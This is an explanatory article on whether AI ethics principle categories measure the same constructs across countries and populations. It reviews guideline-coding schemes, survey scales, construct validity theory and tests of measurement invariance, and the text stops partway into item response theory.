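# Whether AI ethics principle categories measure the same thing across cultures and populations

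## AI ethics principles, public surveys and what it means to measure a value

AI ethics principles are short statements of what the makers and users of artificial intelligence ought to respect, such as privacy, fairness, transparency and human autonomy. Governments, companies and professional bodies published most of them after 2016. Public opinion researchers have since used the same labels as principle categories, which means they write survey questions about each principle or sort interview answers under it, then compare countries or social groups on the results. Well before AI ethics existed as a field, psychologists and survey methodologists had developed ways to test whether a category measures the same thing in every population.

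Suppose a survey asks adults in two countries how concerned they are about AI and privacy, on a scale from one to seven, and the averages are 5.6 and 4.4. The difference could have several explanations, and the averages alone are not enough to tell which is right. People in the first country may worry more. The two populations may have different things in mind, such as companies collecting personal data in one country and relatives reading private messages in the other. Or both may worry equally about the same thing, but people in the second country may avoid the top of the scale.

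The difference matters in practice for pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to reflect or serve differing human values instead of one average. Developers attempting this need a description of what each population values, and surveys can readily provide one.

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, gave 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia a series of choices between two AI systems, each with four ethical features. They then estimated a weight for each feature, meaning how strongly it drew people towards a system. Privacy had a weight of 0.372 in Australia and 0.076 in China. Weights in this kind of choice model also shrink when people choose less consistently, whatever their values, so the roughly fivefold gap may not mean a fivefold difference in how much people value privacy. Carroll and colleagues' test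 showed that the countries differ in preferences, consistency or both, but did not distinguish between these possibilities.

Differences in how consistently people chose probably don't explain the whole gap. Erratic choosing would shrink all of a country's weights by the same factor, yet privacy weighs about twice as much as justice and fairness in Australia and about half as much in China. The Chinese estimates are imprecise, so their exact order is uncertain. Chinese respondents may care less about privacy, or they may have read the phrase about privacy differently. They also came from a different online panel than everyone else.

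### Where the categories came from

The eleven principles in that experiment come from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), a study of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted the tags into thirteen categories, drawing on the philosophical literature on ethics, and merged two of the categories into others because their meanings seemed close enough. Carroll and colleagues count 63 distinct codes under the eleven remaining labels.

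| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Codes under the label |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | transparency, explainability, disclosure, communication and four others |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | fairness, non-discrimination, diversity, redress, access and distribution, and eleven others |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, harm, precaution and five others |
| Responsibility | 60 | responsibility, accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
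| Privacy | 47 | privacy, personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | benefits, beneficence, well-being, peace, social good, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | freedom, autonomy, consent, choice, self-determination, liberty, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | sustainability, environment, energy, resources |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | solidarity, social security, cohesion |

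The labels differ a good deal in how much they cover. Trust covers only trust, while justice and fairness includes the views that a hiring algorithm should not treat women worse than men, that people should be able to appeal against an automated decision, and that everyone should have access to AI. A person could easily hold one of these views without the others.

A category with few codes can still be unclear. Privacy has just two, and Jobin and colleagues found that guideline writers often left the word undefined. Most of those who explained it tied it to data protection and data security, and a few linked it to freedom or trust. In the freedom and autonomy category, some writers meant the freedom to flourish or to withdraw consent, while others meant freedom from manipulation or surveillance. The categories also overlap. Issuers who explained what they meant by harm mostly named discrimination,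 violations of privacy and bodily injury, and the first two also belong to other categories. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the documents converge on five principles (the top five in the table, each present in more than half of the documents) but differ substantially on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into practice.

Jessica Fjeld, who led a similar project at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had the same doubt from the start. In an interview, the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalls collecting new sets of principles in open browser tabs, noticing the recurring vocabulary and wondering "how similar was it really?" She wanted a yardstick. Her team's study, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), covered 36 documents and sorted their contents into eight themes:

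- fairness and non-discrimination
- privacy
- accountability
- transparency and explainability
- safety and security
- professional responsibility
- human control of technology
- promotion of human values

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reports in its review of earlier work that the first theme appeared in all 36 documents and the last two in 69% of them. Fjeld's team made human control a separate theme, while Jobin's list has no separate category for it. The team also separated accountability from professional responsibility, which Jobin's list covers with a single responsibility category.

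Corrêa and colleagues then produced a third scheme, using 200 documents from 37 countries. They merged similar principles under longer names, and kept a group separate only if it had more than ten mentions and would not fit into another group without changing that group's description. The resulting seventeen principles group some terms differently from Jobin's scheme. Corrêa and colleagues associate informed consent with privacy, whereas Jobin's scheme puts consent under freedom and autonomy. They also take diversity and accessibility out of justice and fairness to form a separate principle, group trustworthiness with reliability, safety and security, and combine beneficence and non-maleficence into one principle.

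These decisions are all defensible. But if a survey respondent says companies should ask before using her data, a researcher could reasonably count her as caring about autonomy under one scheme and about privacy under the other. If answers like hers are more common in one country than in another, the choice of scheme will change how the two countries compare on both categories.

### From guidelines to questionnaires

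All three schemes summarise what institutions wrote. The researchers grouped words that seemed to them similar in meaning. They did not check whether members of the public who care about one item in a group also care about the others, and they had no reason to do so when mapping documents.

The sample of institutions was also uneven. American and British issuers account for 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues analysed, and no African or South American country appears except through international bodies. The team could include only documents in the five European languages its members read. Corrêa and colleagues, whose languages included Spanish and Portuguese, still found only seven documents from Latin America and one from Africa. They attribute part of this to searching for guidelines, which misses normative debate that takes other forms. For instance, they note that 17 of the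 55 African Union member states have data protection and privacy legislation.

Researchers then used the lists in studies of the public. Carroll and colleagues had to reduce each of Jobin's eleven principles to a description that participants could read at a glance, and they described justice and fairness as "designed to be fair in operation". They acknowledge that the concepts are too broad to summarise properly in so little space. This phrase replaces the sixteen codes under justice and fairness, so each participant has to decide whether being fair includes a right of appeal or equal access.

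The same lists turn up in research on people far from the institutions that wrote them. *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* opens its literature review with principles from the US government, UNESCO and the European Commission's expert group. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a review of Chinese academic writing on the subject, found 110 papers that referred to ethical guidelines. More than half of these drew on European guidelines and about a quarter on guidelines from the Chinese government. This makes shared vocabulary weaker evidence of shared meaning. Scholars in Beijing and Brussels may use the same headings because they have read the same documents, which is little evidence of how the public in either city thinks about privacy.

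### Early comparisons of national documents

Before there was much survey data, researchers looked for national differences in the guidelines themselves. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) searched 100 sets of principles from 29 countries, published between 2016 and 2022, for word patterns such as "Transparen" and "Fair", and recorded 521 hits across 33 keywords. Transparency was the most frequent principle in North America, Europe and Asia. Fairness came second in Europe and accountability second in Asia. The most frequent principles in Canadian documents included sustainability, autonomy and well-being, while those in American documents included fairness, accountability and security. Colombia's included transparency, privacy and non-discrimination, and Chile's included sustainability, inclusiveness and democracy.

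These results are preliminary, and the data for some countries are sparse. The United States supplied 167 of the 521 hits, South Africa six and Chile four, so a "national" profile can rest on a single document. Two countries might also differ only because one published its guidelines earlier. Corrêa and colleagues found that fairness, reliability and dignity were the most cited principles in documents from 2014, when transparency was not in the top ten, and that transparency had become the dominant concern by 2018.

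A keyword count also misses differences in meaning. The South African entry in Tidjon and Khomh's data is a set of recommendations from Research ICT Africa, a research institute. One recommendation is to protect "individual and collective privacy rights" when data cross borders. The count records this as privacy, as it would for any American document that contains the word, so the comparison leaves out the idea that a community, and not only a person, can have a right to privacy.

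### Constructs, indicators and invariance

Researchers infer a person's concern about privacy from answers or behaviour, because they cannot observe it directly. An attribute inferred this way is called a construct. An indicator, or item, is a question or coded answer that researchers take as evidence of a construct.

The survey by Carroll and colleagues, for example, measures the construct of a person's general attitude to AI with four indicators, which are statements including "I believe that AI will improve my life" and "I think AI technology is positive for humanity". People who agreed with one tended to agree with the others, which is some evidence that a single attitude lies behind all four, although the statement about humanity was less closely related to that attitude than the rest. Each of the eleven ethical principles had only one short description. The experiment therefore shows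 how much that description attracted people, but it has no second indicator of privacy, for instance, to check what the first one measured.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. For a privacy score, this evidence could include findings that answers to several privacy questions are correlated and that people with high scores are more careful about sharing their data. The strength of the evidence can differ between populations. For example, a questionnaire validated in Germany may still be untested in Kenya.

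Comparing populations also requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the construct give the same distribution of answers whatever group they belong to. As a rough analogy, suppose two cities each have a thermometer in the main square, and the second reads three degrees too high. People there can still tell a warm day from a cold one and work out how much hotter July is than May, but comparisons between the cities will be off by three degrees. If the marks on the second thermometer are also too close together, it will overstate the rise from May to July. If it hangs in direct sunlight, it is partly measuring something other than air temperature.

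A survey can fail in similar ways. One population may give higher answers at the same level of concern, its answers may rise more steeply as concern increases, or the question may also pick up a different concern. An engineer can compare two thermometers by carrying one to the other city or dipping both in ice water. Survey researchers have no equivalent check for concern about privacy, because they don't know in advance of a group of Australians and a group of Chinese respondents whose true levels are equal. They have to look for the fault indirectly, in how answers to several indicators relate to one another within each group. A formal model of invariance specifies which of those relations must match.

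## Whether the principle categories are distinct constructs within one population

Comparing two countries' scores on a category assumes that the category measures a single thing in each country. If Australians' opinions about discrimination, appeals and access to AI have little connection, an Australian "fairness" score is an average of unrelated opinions, and comparing it with a Chinese score won't show which country cares more about fairness. Separate categories may also measure the same thing. People who want strict rules for AI may rate fairness, privacy and transparency all highly, in which case all three scores reflect that one preference. Researchers can check for both problems within a single population, and some have done so for scales built from AI principles.

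### What counts as evidence of validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) is the classic account of construct validity. It deals with attributes, such as anxiety, that have no accepted standard to check a test against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed stating how the attribute should relate to other attributes and to behaviour, then testing those predictions. They called the set of predictions a nomological network. When a prediction fails, the test may measure something else, the theory may be wrong, or the study may be flawed, and the failure alone does not show which.

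A scale of concern about AI and privacy, for example, should have questions that cover what the concept includes, such as data collection, surveillance and leaks. The answers should correlate in the pattern that the theory predicts (internal structure). The scores should correlate with those from an established questionnaire on online privacy (convergence), and much less with scores for fairness or for liking technology in general (separation). They should also fit the rest of the network, including its predictions about behaviour.

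Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in a 1989 chapter that all such evidence contributes to one overall judgement about how people interpret and use a score, so the same questionnaire might support one conclusion but not another. He also wrote that a test can go wrong in two general ways, by leaving out part of the construct or by producing scores that vary for reasons unrelated to it.

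Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected much of this in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Correlations don't determine what a test measures. If height and weight correlated perfectly in some population, a bathroom scale there would still measure weight. A researcher who accepts this definition must explain what in a respondent's mind corresponds to "justice and fairness" and how it leads the respondent to choose 5 instead of 4 on the answer scale. None of the AI ethics scales below comes with such an explanation. The standard is harsh for a young field, since many established psychological tests would also fail it, but it is a useful reminder that two attitudes can correlate in one population without being the same attitude.

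### Whether the construct causes the answers

Most scale developers assume what psychologists call reflective measurement, in which the construct causes the answers. The usual model for a person's answer to item *i* is

*x*ᵢ = *τ*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*η* + *ε*ᵢ

where *η* is the person's level of the construct and *ε*ᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. The loading *λ*ᵢ is how much the expected answer changes when the construct rises by one unit, and the intercept *τ*ᵢ is the expected answer when the construct is at zero.

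In the model, the items share only *η*, so if the researcher rescales every variable to have a standard deviation of one, the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose three privacy questions correlate at 0.42, 0.48 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 reproduce all three figures (for example, 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42). This isn't much of a test, because three loadings can usually reproduce three correlations. A fourth question adds three more correlations but only one more loading, so the model can fail to fit the data. Confirmatory factor analysis runs this kind of check on a grouping of items that the researcher specified in advance, while exploratory factor analysis searches the data for groupings.

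Formative measurement works the other way round, with the answers making up an index:

*η* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Socioeconomic status is the standard example. A researcher might compute it from income, education and occupation, weighting each by how much it should count. Losing a job lowers a person's status on this index, but low status on the index did not cause the job loss. The components need not correlate, so a lack of correlation is not evidence against the index. Its validity depends on whether the set of components is complete, each is well measured and the weights are defensible. Dropping a component changes what the index means, whereas dropping one of several good reflective items mostly makes the measurement less precise.

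Justice and fairness looks more like an index, since Jobin and colleagues grouped its sixteen codes by meaning and did not propose a single attitude behind them. A general sense of justice could still shape people's opinions on all of them, and researchers can use factor analysis to look for signs of one. They could also combine the two approaches by measuring attitudes to discrimination, appeals and access as separate reflective constructs, with several questions for each, and then adding the three scores.

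A developer who assumes that a category is a reflective construct will delete questions that correlate poorly with the rest. If the category is instead an index, the deleted questions may be the ones that add new information.

### Scales that treat each principle as a construct

The Korean questionnaire AT-EAI (attitudes toward the ethics of artificial intelligence) separates the principles most clearly. Its developers tested it on 1,076 Korean university students, as *Evaluation of attitudes of university students towards artificial intelligence* reports in its literature review. They cut the questionnaire from 42 items to 17, covering fairness, transparency, non-maleficence, privacy and responsibility. In an exploratory analysis, the items formed five groups, and a five-factor confirmatory model fitted well.

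The five factors largely reappeared in a Turkish version of the scale. Ağaoğlu, Tarsuslu and colleagues (2025), in *Turkish adaptation of the artificial intelligence ethics scale (EAI)*, gave it to 656 nursing students at one university and found that no two factors shared more than 31% of their variance, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.56. Students who cared strongly about privacy, for example, were only moderately likely to care strongly about transparency. General approval or disapproval of AI could not explain this result by itself.

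The principles may separate partly because the questions about each one are narrow. Ağaoğlu and colleagues report Cronbach's alphas, which measure how consistently people answer a set of items, between 0.85 and 0.95. With three or four items per principle, alphas that high imply an average correlation of roughly 0.6 or more between items on the same principle. Questions that nearly repeat each other produce highly correlated answers, so five sets of them will separate easily, but each set may cover only a small part of its principle.

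Interviews can suggest what a short scale misses. *An Investigation of University Students' Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Asiksoy, 2024) surveyed 355 engineering and education students with the AT-EAI, then interviewed 23 students at Near East University in North Cyprus. On privacy, women talked more about legal compliance and data security, while men focused on financial information. When discussing transparency, education students mentioned user-friendly language and the handling of feedback and complaints. Jobin and colleagues' scheme would put at least some complaints under justice and fairness, as a form of redress.

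In *Measuring attitudes toward responsible AI in engineering*, Mirsch, Knoth and colleagues (2026) started from the same five principles and adapted and expanded the Korean questions for engineering. They kept 31 of the initial 54 items after consulting 21 experts and a group of engineering students, then surveyed 235 engineering students and professionals in Germany. The resulting scale, RAISE (Responsible AI Attitudes Specific to Engineering), has three factors rather than five: do-no-harm, transparency and privacy.

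| Model | Items | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five principles | 31 | .661 | .068 | .082 |
| Fairness, non-maleficence and responsibility merged | 20 | .760 | .080 | .082 |
| Final three-factor model | 15 | .917 | .052 | .061 |

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits the data than one in which no items are related, and researchers usually want a value of at least .90. The other two indices measure how far the model is from the data, so lower values are better, and .08 is a common upper limit.

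After the first model failed, Mirsch and colleagues removed the items with loadings below .40, which left only two of the eight fairness items. When they refitted the five-factor model, fairness correlated at .954 with non-maleficence and .985 with responsibility, and they merged the three principles into one, do-no-harm. They then removed or reassigned further items, partly using statistics that indicate which changes would improve the fit.

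This is only weak evidence that German engineers see fairness, responsibility and avoiding harm as one thing. The .985 correlation involves just two fairness items, from a set written to cover accessibility, representativeness, correctability and equality, among other things. The seven do-no-harm items in the final scale are about matters such as external audits, public concerns and clear responsibility for outcomes, and none mentions discrimination or equal treatment. If fairness is closer to an index, deleting the poorly correlated items removed much of its content before anyone could see how it related to responsibility.

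Wording may also have shaped the factors. All three transparency items in the final scale are negative statements, but none of the do-no-harm items are. One transparency item, for instance, says that AI systems "do not have to explain the reasoning behind their outcomes". People who tend to agree with any statement will answer the negative items alike, regardless of their views on transparency. Three of the do-no-harm items mention accepting extra time and costs, so they may partly measure willingness to accept delay and expense.

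The final fit probably makes the scale look better than it is, because Mirsch and colleagues revised the model and tested it on the same 235 people. They acknowledge that the work was partly exploratory and recommend a new sample. The loadings are also modest, and the do-no-harm factor explains only about a quarter of the variation in an average item. Self-rated knowledge of privacy principles correlated weakly with privacy attitudes (.169), and the equivalent correlations for transparency and do-no-harm were close to zero. These correlations are weak evidence either way, because Mirsch and colleagues had no firm prediction about them.

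Mirsch and colleagues also say the scale shows measurement invariance across demographic groups, because they found no significant differences in average scores by gender, engineering field or employment status. Two groups can have the same average on a question they understand differently, so equal averages don't establish invariance.

The contrast between Korea, Türkiye and Germany is hard to interpret. The German study used different questions, a smaller sample and people from one profession, any of which could explain why the five principles did not emerge as separate constructs there. A near-perfect correlation between two attitudes among German engineers might also not hold in the general public, because similar training might lead engineers who hold one attitude to hold the other.

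Other scales have also ended up with fewer distinctions than they started with. *Construction and validation of the AI Ethics Scale in language research* describes a questionnaire on ethical awareness and responsibility for language researchers. Exploratory analysis found two factors, but the final version has one factor and five items. A Korean test of AI ethics awareness has 24 items in eight categories, ranging from transparency to robot rights, but produces a single total score. *Influence of AI ethics awareness, attitude, anxiety, and self-efficacy* reports an alpha of 0.67 for this test among nursing students, compared with 0.81 when its developers first tested it. Neither figure shows whether the eight categories are distinct, since alpha can be acceptably high when items measure several related things.

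### Ratings that depend on the scenario

Questionnaires like AT-EAI ask about AI in general. In *Octagon measurement*, Yuko Ikkatai, Tilman Hartwig and colleagues in Japan instead asked people to rate four fictional AI projects on each of the eight themes from Fjeld's Harvard study. The projects involved recreating a dead singer's performance, recommending products to shoppers, building autonomous weapons and predicting crime. The survey ran online in September 2020 with 1,029 respondents across Japan, according to Kanazawa University's press release *AI 技術に対する社会の態度を「オクタゴン測定」で数値化* (2022). Respondents gave each project one rating per theme, from 1 (fine as it is) to 5 (needs vastly more care than now).

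Autonomous weapons scored high on every theme except privacy, so respondents were not just repeating one overall opinion of the weapons project across the eight themes. Older people were more critical in all four scenarios. Differences by gender and by understanding of AI depended on the theme and the scenario, which is another hint that the themes are not interchangeable.

These findings still fall well short of showing eight distinct constructs. Nearly everyone may agree that autonomous weapons raise fewer privacy problems than safety problems. The averages for the two themes would then differ even if the respondents most worried about privacy were also the most worried about safety. Factor analysis depends on how individuals differ from one another, which a chart of averages doesn't show.

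The ratings also combine a person's values with her beliefs about the technology. Someone who cares a lot about privacy but doesn't think an autonomous weapon threatens it should give that project a low privacy rating. The explanations given to respondents may also affect the ratings. Ikkatai and colleagues caution that the themes need careful explanation, and in the University of Tokyo's *Measuring trust in AI* (2022), Hartwig says that many AI topics needed more explanation than the team had expected.

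Hartwig and Ikkatai surveyed 1,108 people in Japan and 1,063 in the United States, using the same four scenarios with another set of questions. After each scenario, respondents said how much they agreed with the research and then rated it on twelve seven-point scales. One scale ran from very fair to not fair at all, and another from sufficient to insufficient transparency. Together, the thirteen items cover ethical, social and legal issues and draw on an older scale from business ethics.

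Within each scenario, all twelve ratings correlated strongly with their total, at 0.77 to 0.92. Hartwig and Ikkatai take this as a sign of a consistent scale. But the correlations could also be high because people decided whether they liked the research and then expressed that opinion twelve times. Some may have given every item the same rating, which is a response style, a habit of using the answer scale in a certain way whatever the question. Hartwig and Ikkatai found that three dimensions accounted for over 80% of the variation in the answers, but they did not test a confirmatory model with ethics, society and law as separate factors.

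They then shortened the scale by looking for the items that best predicted all the others. The three they chose ask whether the research is ethically correct, whether it is favourable from a traditional perspective, and whether policies and laws are sufficient. When they tried every possible set of three items in a second analysis, the best sets tended to include one item from each of the ethical, social and legal blocks. This is some evidence that the blocks differ, but the items in each block were also next to each other in the questionnaire, and all four legal items used the words "sufficient" and "insufficient", which could produce the same pattern. Items that predict the others well may also be poor measures of anything distinct, because they summarise what the other items measure.

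The design allows a more direct check on whether a category such as fairness is stable. If it is, a person's fairness rating for one scenario should resemble their fairness ratings for the other three more than it resembles their other ratings of the same scenario. Hartwig and Ikkatai report that each item correlated at 0.58 to 0.74 with the sum of the same item in the other scenarios. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.77 to 0.92 above because the totals contain different numbers of items. Assuming that the correlations within each set are about equal, the correlation between a single pair of ratings works out to roughly 0.55 to 0.85 for different questions about the same scenario, and 0.45 to 0.65 for the same question about different scenarios.

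Answers to different questions about the same scenario seem to correlate more strongly than answers to the same question across scenarios, although the ranges overlap. Hartwig and Ikkatai conclude that no general attitude to the ethics of AI research carries over from one scenario to all the others. That seems too strong, because correlations of this size suggest that something carries over, whether a general attitude to AI or a response style. But they are little evidence that a "fairness" rating mainly reflects how much a person cares about fairness.

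### What a single rating can show

The Octagon survey had one rating per theme in each scenario, and Carroll and colleagues' experiment had one phrase per principle. This is common. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *How Reliable Are AI User Studies?*, found that 19 of 43 studies of how people perceive fairness in AI relied on single questions. Only one of the 43 had even partly validated its measure.

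A single question can still be informative. It can show that people prefer one phrase to another, that a warning about data leaks changes their answers, or that a population's answers to identical wording have shifted since last year. The difficulty comes when a researcher treats the answer as a measure of the principle. In the reflective model, assuming that the construct and the other influences are unrelated, the variance of an item is

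Var(*x*) = *λ*²Var(*η*) + Var(*ε*)

and a survey with one item reveals only the total on the left. A precise question about privacy and a vague one that mostly picks up enthusiasm for technology could have exactly the same variance. Asking the same people again a few weeks later helps to estimate how much of their answers is random. It doesn't help with stable influences, such as a general dislike of AI or an unusual reading of the word "fair", because these affect both answers in the same way.

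Even a scale with several questions needs to be checked in each new setting. Tolsdorf and colleagues piloted four questionnaires on 122 Americans for a planned study of AI chatbots. One was adapted from a workplace scale that distinguishes several kinds of fairness, but when applied to AI, its items formed a single factor. A trust scale designed for intelligent systems produced three factors instead of its original four. An AI literacy scale performed so badly that the team abandoned it, even though earlier research had validated it. The sample was small, so the trust and fairness results in particular need repeating.

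Surveys that compare many principles rarely have room for four or five questions on each. Researchers could ask a random subset of respondents the longer set of questions, then use those answers to estimate how much the single rating for each principle reflects views on that principle and how much it reflects general approval of AI.

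## How measurement invariance is defined and tested

Measurement invariance has a short formal definition:

P(*x* | *η*, *g*) = P(*x* | *η*)

where *x* is a person's answers, *η* her level of the construct and *g* the group she belongs to. For someone who already knows how concerned a respondent is about privacy, learning her country would not improve a guess at her answers.

Gideon Mellenbergh introduced this definition in 1989, and Meredith (1993) worked out what it implies for factor analysis in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. The definition allows countries to differ in their concern by any amount, and requires only that equally concerned people answer alike, whatever their country. People can be grouped by any characteristic, including sex, age or language, but evidence about one grouping doesn't show whether a test is invariant across another. Meredith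 pointed out that a test could be invariant between men and women but not once each sex is divided by age.

### Four levels of invariance

In the factor model, the definition becomes a set of conditions on the intercepts, loadings and errors, each of which may now depend on the group:

*x*ᵢ = *τ*ᵢ(*g*) + *λ*ᵢ(*g*)*η* + *ε*ᵢ(*g*)

Concern about privacy has no natural zero or unit, so the researcher has to choose them, for instance by setting the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 in one country. Each further level of invariance lets the researcher apply more of that scale to the other countries.

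| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | The structure of the answers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Covariances and regression slopes |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Observed scores, including individuals' scores |

If a question about data leaks groups with the privacy items in one country and with the safety items in another, configural invariance fails, and "privacy" scores from the two countries cover different content. Metric invariance means that the construct has the same unit in every country. A researcher can then ask whether concern rises faster with age in one country than in another, but not which country is more concerned, because the zero points may differ. Scalar invariance means that the zero point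 is also the same. Survey researchers disagree about how strictly a study must meet this condition before comparing averages.

*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) explains that most applied studies skip strict invariance because comparing averages doesn't require it. Meredith was concerned instead with selecting employees and students. If scores contain more random error in one group, equally qualified people from the two groups have different chances of passing the threshold. The same problem arises when a survey reports the share of each population that is "highly concerned", meaning above 6 on a seven-point scale. Where the average is below 6, more random error in the answers puts more people above 6.

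### A worked example

Suppose a survey has three privacy items and true concern is zero in both countries, so the expected answers equal the intercepts. The intercepts are all 3.0 in country A, and 3.0, 3.0 and 3.6 in country B. The scale averages are then 3.0 and 3.2, and the difference comes entirely from the third item.

Now suppose every intercept is 3.0 and true concern is 1 in both countries, but the loadings are 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. The expected answers are 3.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 in A and 3.0 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 in B, so equally worried populations appear to differ by 0.4. Subtracting a constant would not fix this, because the gap depends on the level of concern. If true concern were −1 in both countries, the expected answers would be 2.2 in A and 2.6 in B, and B would look more worried.

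A researcher can detect the unequal intercept because people in B give higher answers to one item and not to the other two. If every loading in B is half its value in A, the answers from B are the same as those expected from a population with loadings of 0.8, an average concern of 0.5 and half the spread in concern, so the researcher can't detect the difference in loadings. A metric or scalar test would pass, and the researcher would conclude that people in B worry less.

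The same is true of intercepts. With loadings of 0.8, raising all three intercepts in B from 3.0 to 3.6 has the same effect on the averages as raising true concern by 0.75. Tests of invariance compare items with one another, so they can't detect a distortion that affects all the items in proportion to their loadings. A general habit of choosing high answers could produce a distortion close to this.

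### Testing a whole scale

The usual test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher first fits the configural model, in which the same items belong to the same construct but each country has its own loadings and intercepts. The second model constrains the loadings to be equal across countries, and the third also constrains the intercepts while letting average levels of the construct differ. The models are nested, meaning that each is a restricted version of the one before, so the raw fit can't improve from one to the next. The researcher therefore checks how much worse it gets.

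The oldest measure of misfit is the chi-square statistic, *χ*², which grows with the distance between the averages and covariances in the data and those implied by the model. If the new restrictions are true, the increase in chi-square should be no larger than chance would produce. But with thousands of respondents even a trivial difference between countries becomes statistically significant, so most researchers now rely on changes in the fit indices. One of these is

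CFI = 1 − (*χ*²ₘ − *df*ₘ) / (*χ*²₀ − *df*₀)

where *m* is the researcher's model, 0 is the baseline model of unrelated items, and the degrees of freedom, *df*, are the number of averages, variances and covariances in the data minus the number of quantities the model estimates. RMSEA instead measures misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size. A common rule accepts the restrictions if CFI falls by no more than .01 and RMSEA rises by no more than .015.

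Talik, Talik and Grassini followed these steps in *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale (AIAS-4)* (2025). The scale has four statements about AI, which people rate from 1 to 10. The samples were 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States.

| Model | *df* | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 3 | 1.000 | .000 |
| Metric | 9 | .997 | .031 |
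| Partial metric (one loading free) | 7 | 1.000 | .007 |
| Scalar | 17 | .975 | .067 |

When Talik and colleagues made the loadings equal across countries, RMSEA exceeded its limit but CFI did not. They then let the loading of one statement, "I think AI technology is positive for humanity", differ between countries, and both indices became acceptable. Making the intercepts equal worsened the fit well beyond both limits. They concluded that researchers should avoid comparing average attitudes between these countries.

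The scalar result may exaggerate the problem. A model with equal loadings, equal intercepts and freely varying average attitudes would have 15 degrees of freedom, so the reported model seems to have two extra restrictions. Holding the average attitude equal in all three countries would explain them. If the model did hold it equal, real differences in average attitude made the fit worse.

One intercept does look unequal, though. The American averages exceed the Polish ones by 0.45 to 0.55 points on three of the statements and by 1.31 on "I think I will use AI technology in the future". Americans come out as more positive with or without that statement, but leaving it out reduces the average gap from 0.7 points to 0.5.

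### Where the cut-offs come from

The .01 limit for CFI comes from Cheung and Rensvold, who in 2002 simulated surveys of two groups and examined how 20 fit indices changed as they added restrictions. They recommended CFI and two others, partly because these did not depend on sample size or model complexity. Later simulations gave different limits. Meade, Johnson and Braddy found in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* that a limit of .002 generally worked well. By that standard, the fall of .003 in the Polish, British and American data would mean that metric invariance failed on CFI too.

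The limits change again when many countries are compared. In 2014, Rutkowski and Svetina simulated surveys with 10 and 20 groups and found many of the usual criteria unsuitable or in need of adjustment. According to Sokolov (2019), in *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance*, Rutkowski and Svetina proposed allowing CFI to fall by .02 when testing loadings, and later proposed .004 for an estimation method designed for ordered answer categories. The published limits for the same index differ by a factor of ten.

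Sokolov extended the simulations to 10, 30 and 50 groups, similar to the numbers in surveys like the Arab Barometer and the World Values Survey. Each simulated scale had four items with four answer options. He varied how much the loadings and the cut-points between answers differed across groups. In some conditions, he also let pairs of items correlate for reasons other than the construct, as similarly worded questions might.

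CFI usually distinguished fully invariant data from badly non-invariant data, but was less reliable for distinguishing full invariance from small, harmless differences. With ten groups, the metric model's CFI was sometimes .01 to .03 higher in data with large differences in loadings than in data with smaller ones, even though larger differences should lower it.

Other indices did worse when the model omitted the extra link between items. In one condition, loadings and cut-points were identical across all 30 groups, but the Tucker-Lewis index, which is similar to CFI but penalises complexity more, was .938 for the configural model, .968 for the metric model and .976 for the scalar model. A researcher using the common minimum of .95 would have rejected the configural model and stopped, even though the scale measured the construct identically in every group. Sokolov offers revised limits but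 says researchers should use them with great caution.

Part of the difficulty is that one number summarises the fit for dozens of countries. If a question has a different meaning in two countries out of 50, good fit in the other 48 can hide the difference. Small differences across all countries can also add up to poor overall fit without changing any conclusion. CFI also depends on the baseline model, as Braeken emphasises. When the items are strongly correlated, the baseline model fits very badly, so the same absolute misfit lowers CFI less.

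Researchers can calculate a cut-off for the change in fit from their own data instead of using a universal one. Jorgensen, Kite and colleagues, in *Permutation Randomization Methods for Testing Measurement Equivalence and Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, propose shuffling respondents between groups at random many times and recording the change in fit each time. Shuffled groups differ only by chance, so if the real countries produce a larger change than nearly all the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation. Even then, the difference may be too small to matter.

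### Testing single items

A failed test of the whole scale leaves open which question is responsible. Researchers who look for differential item functioning test the questions one at a time, often with item response theory. This models the probability of each answer directly. For a question with two answers, agree and disagree, a common form is

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*η* − *b*)))

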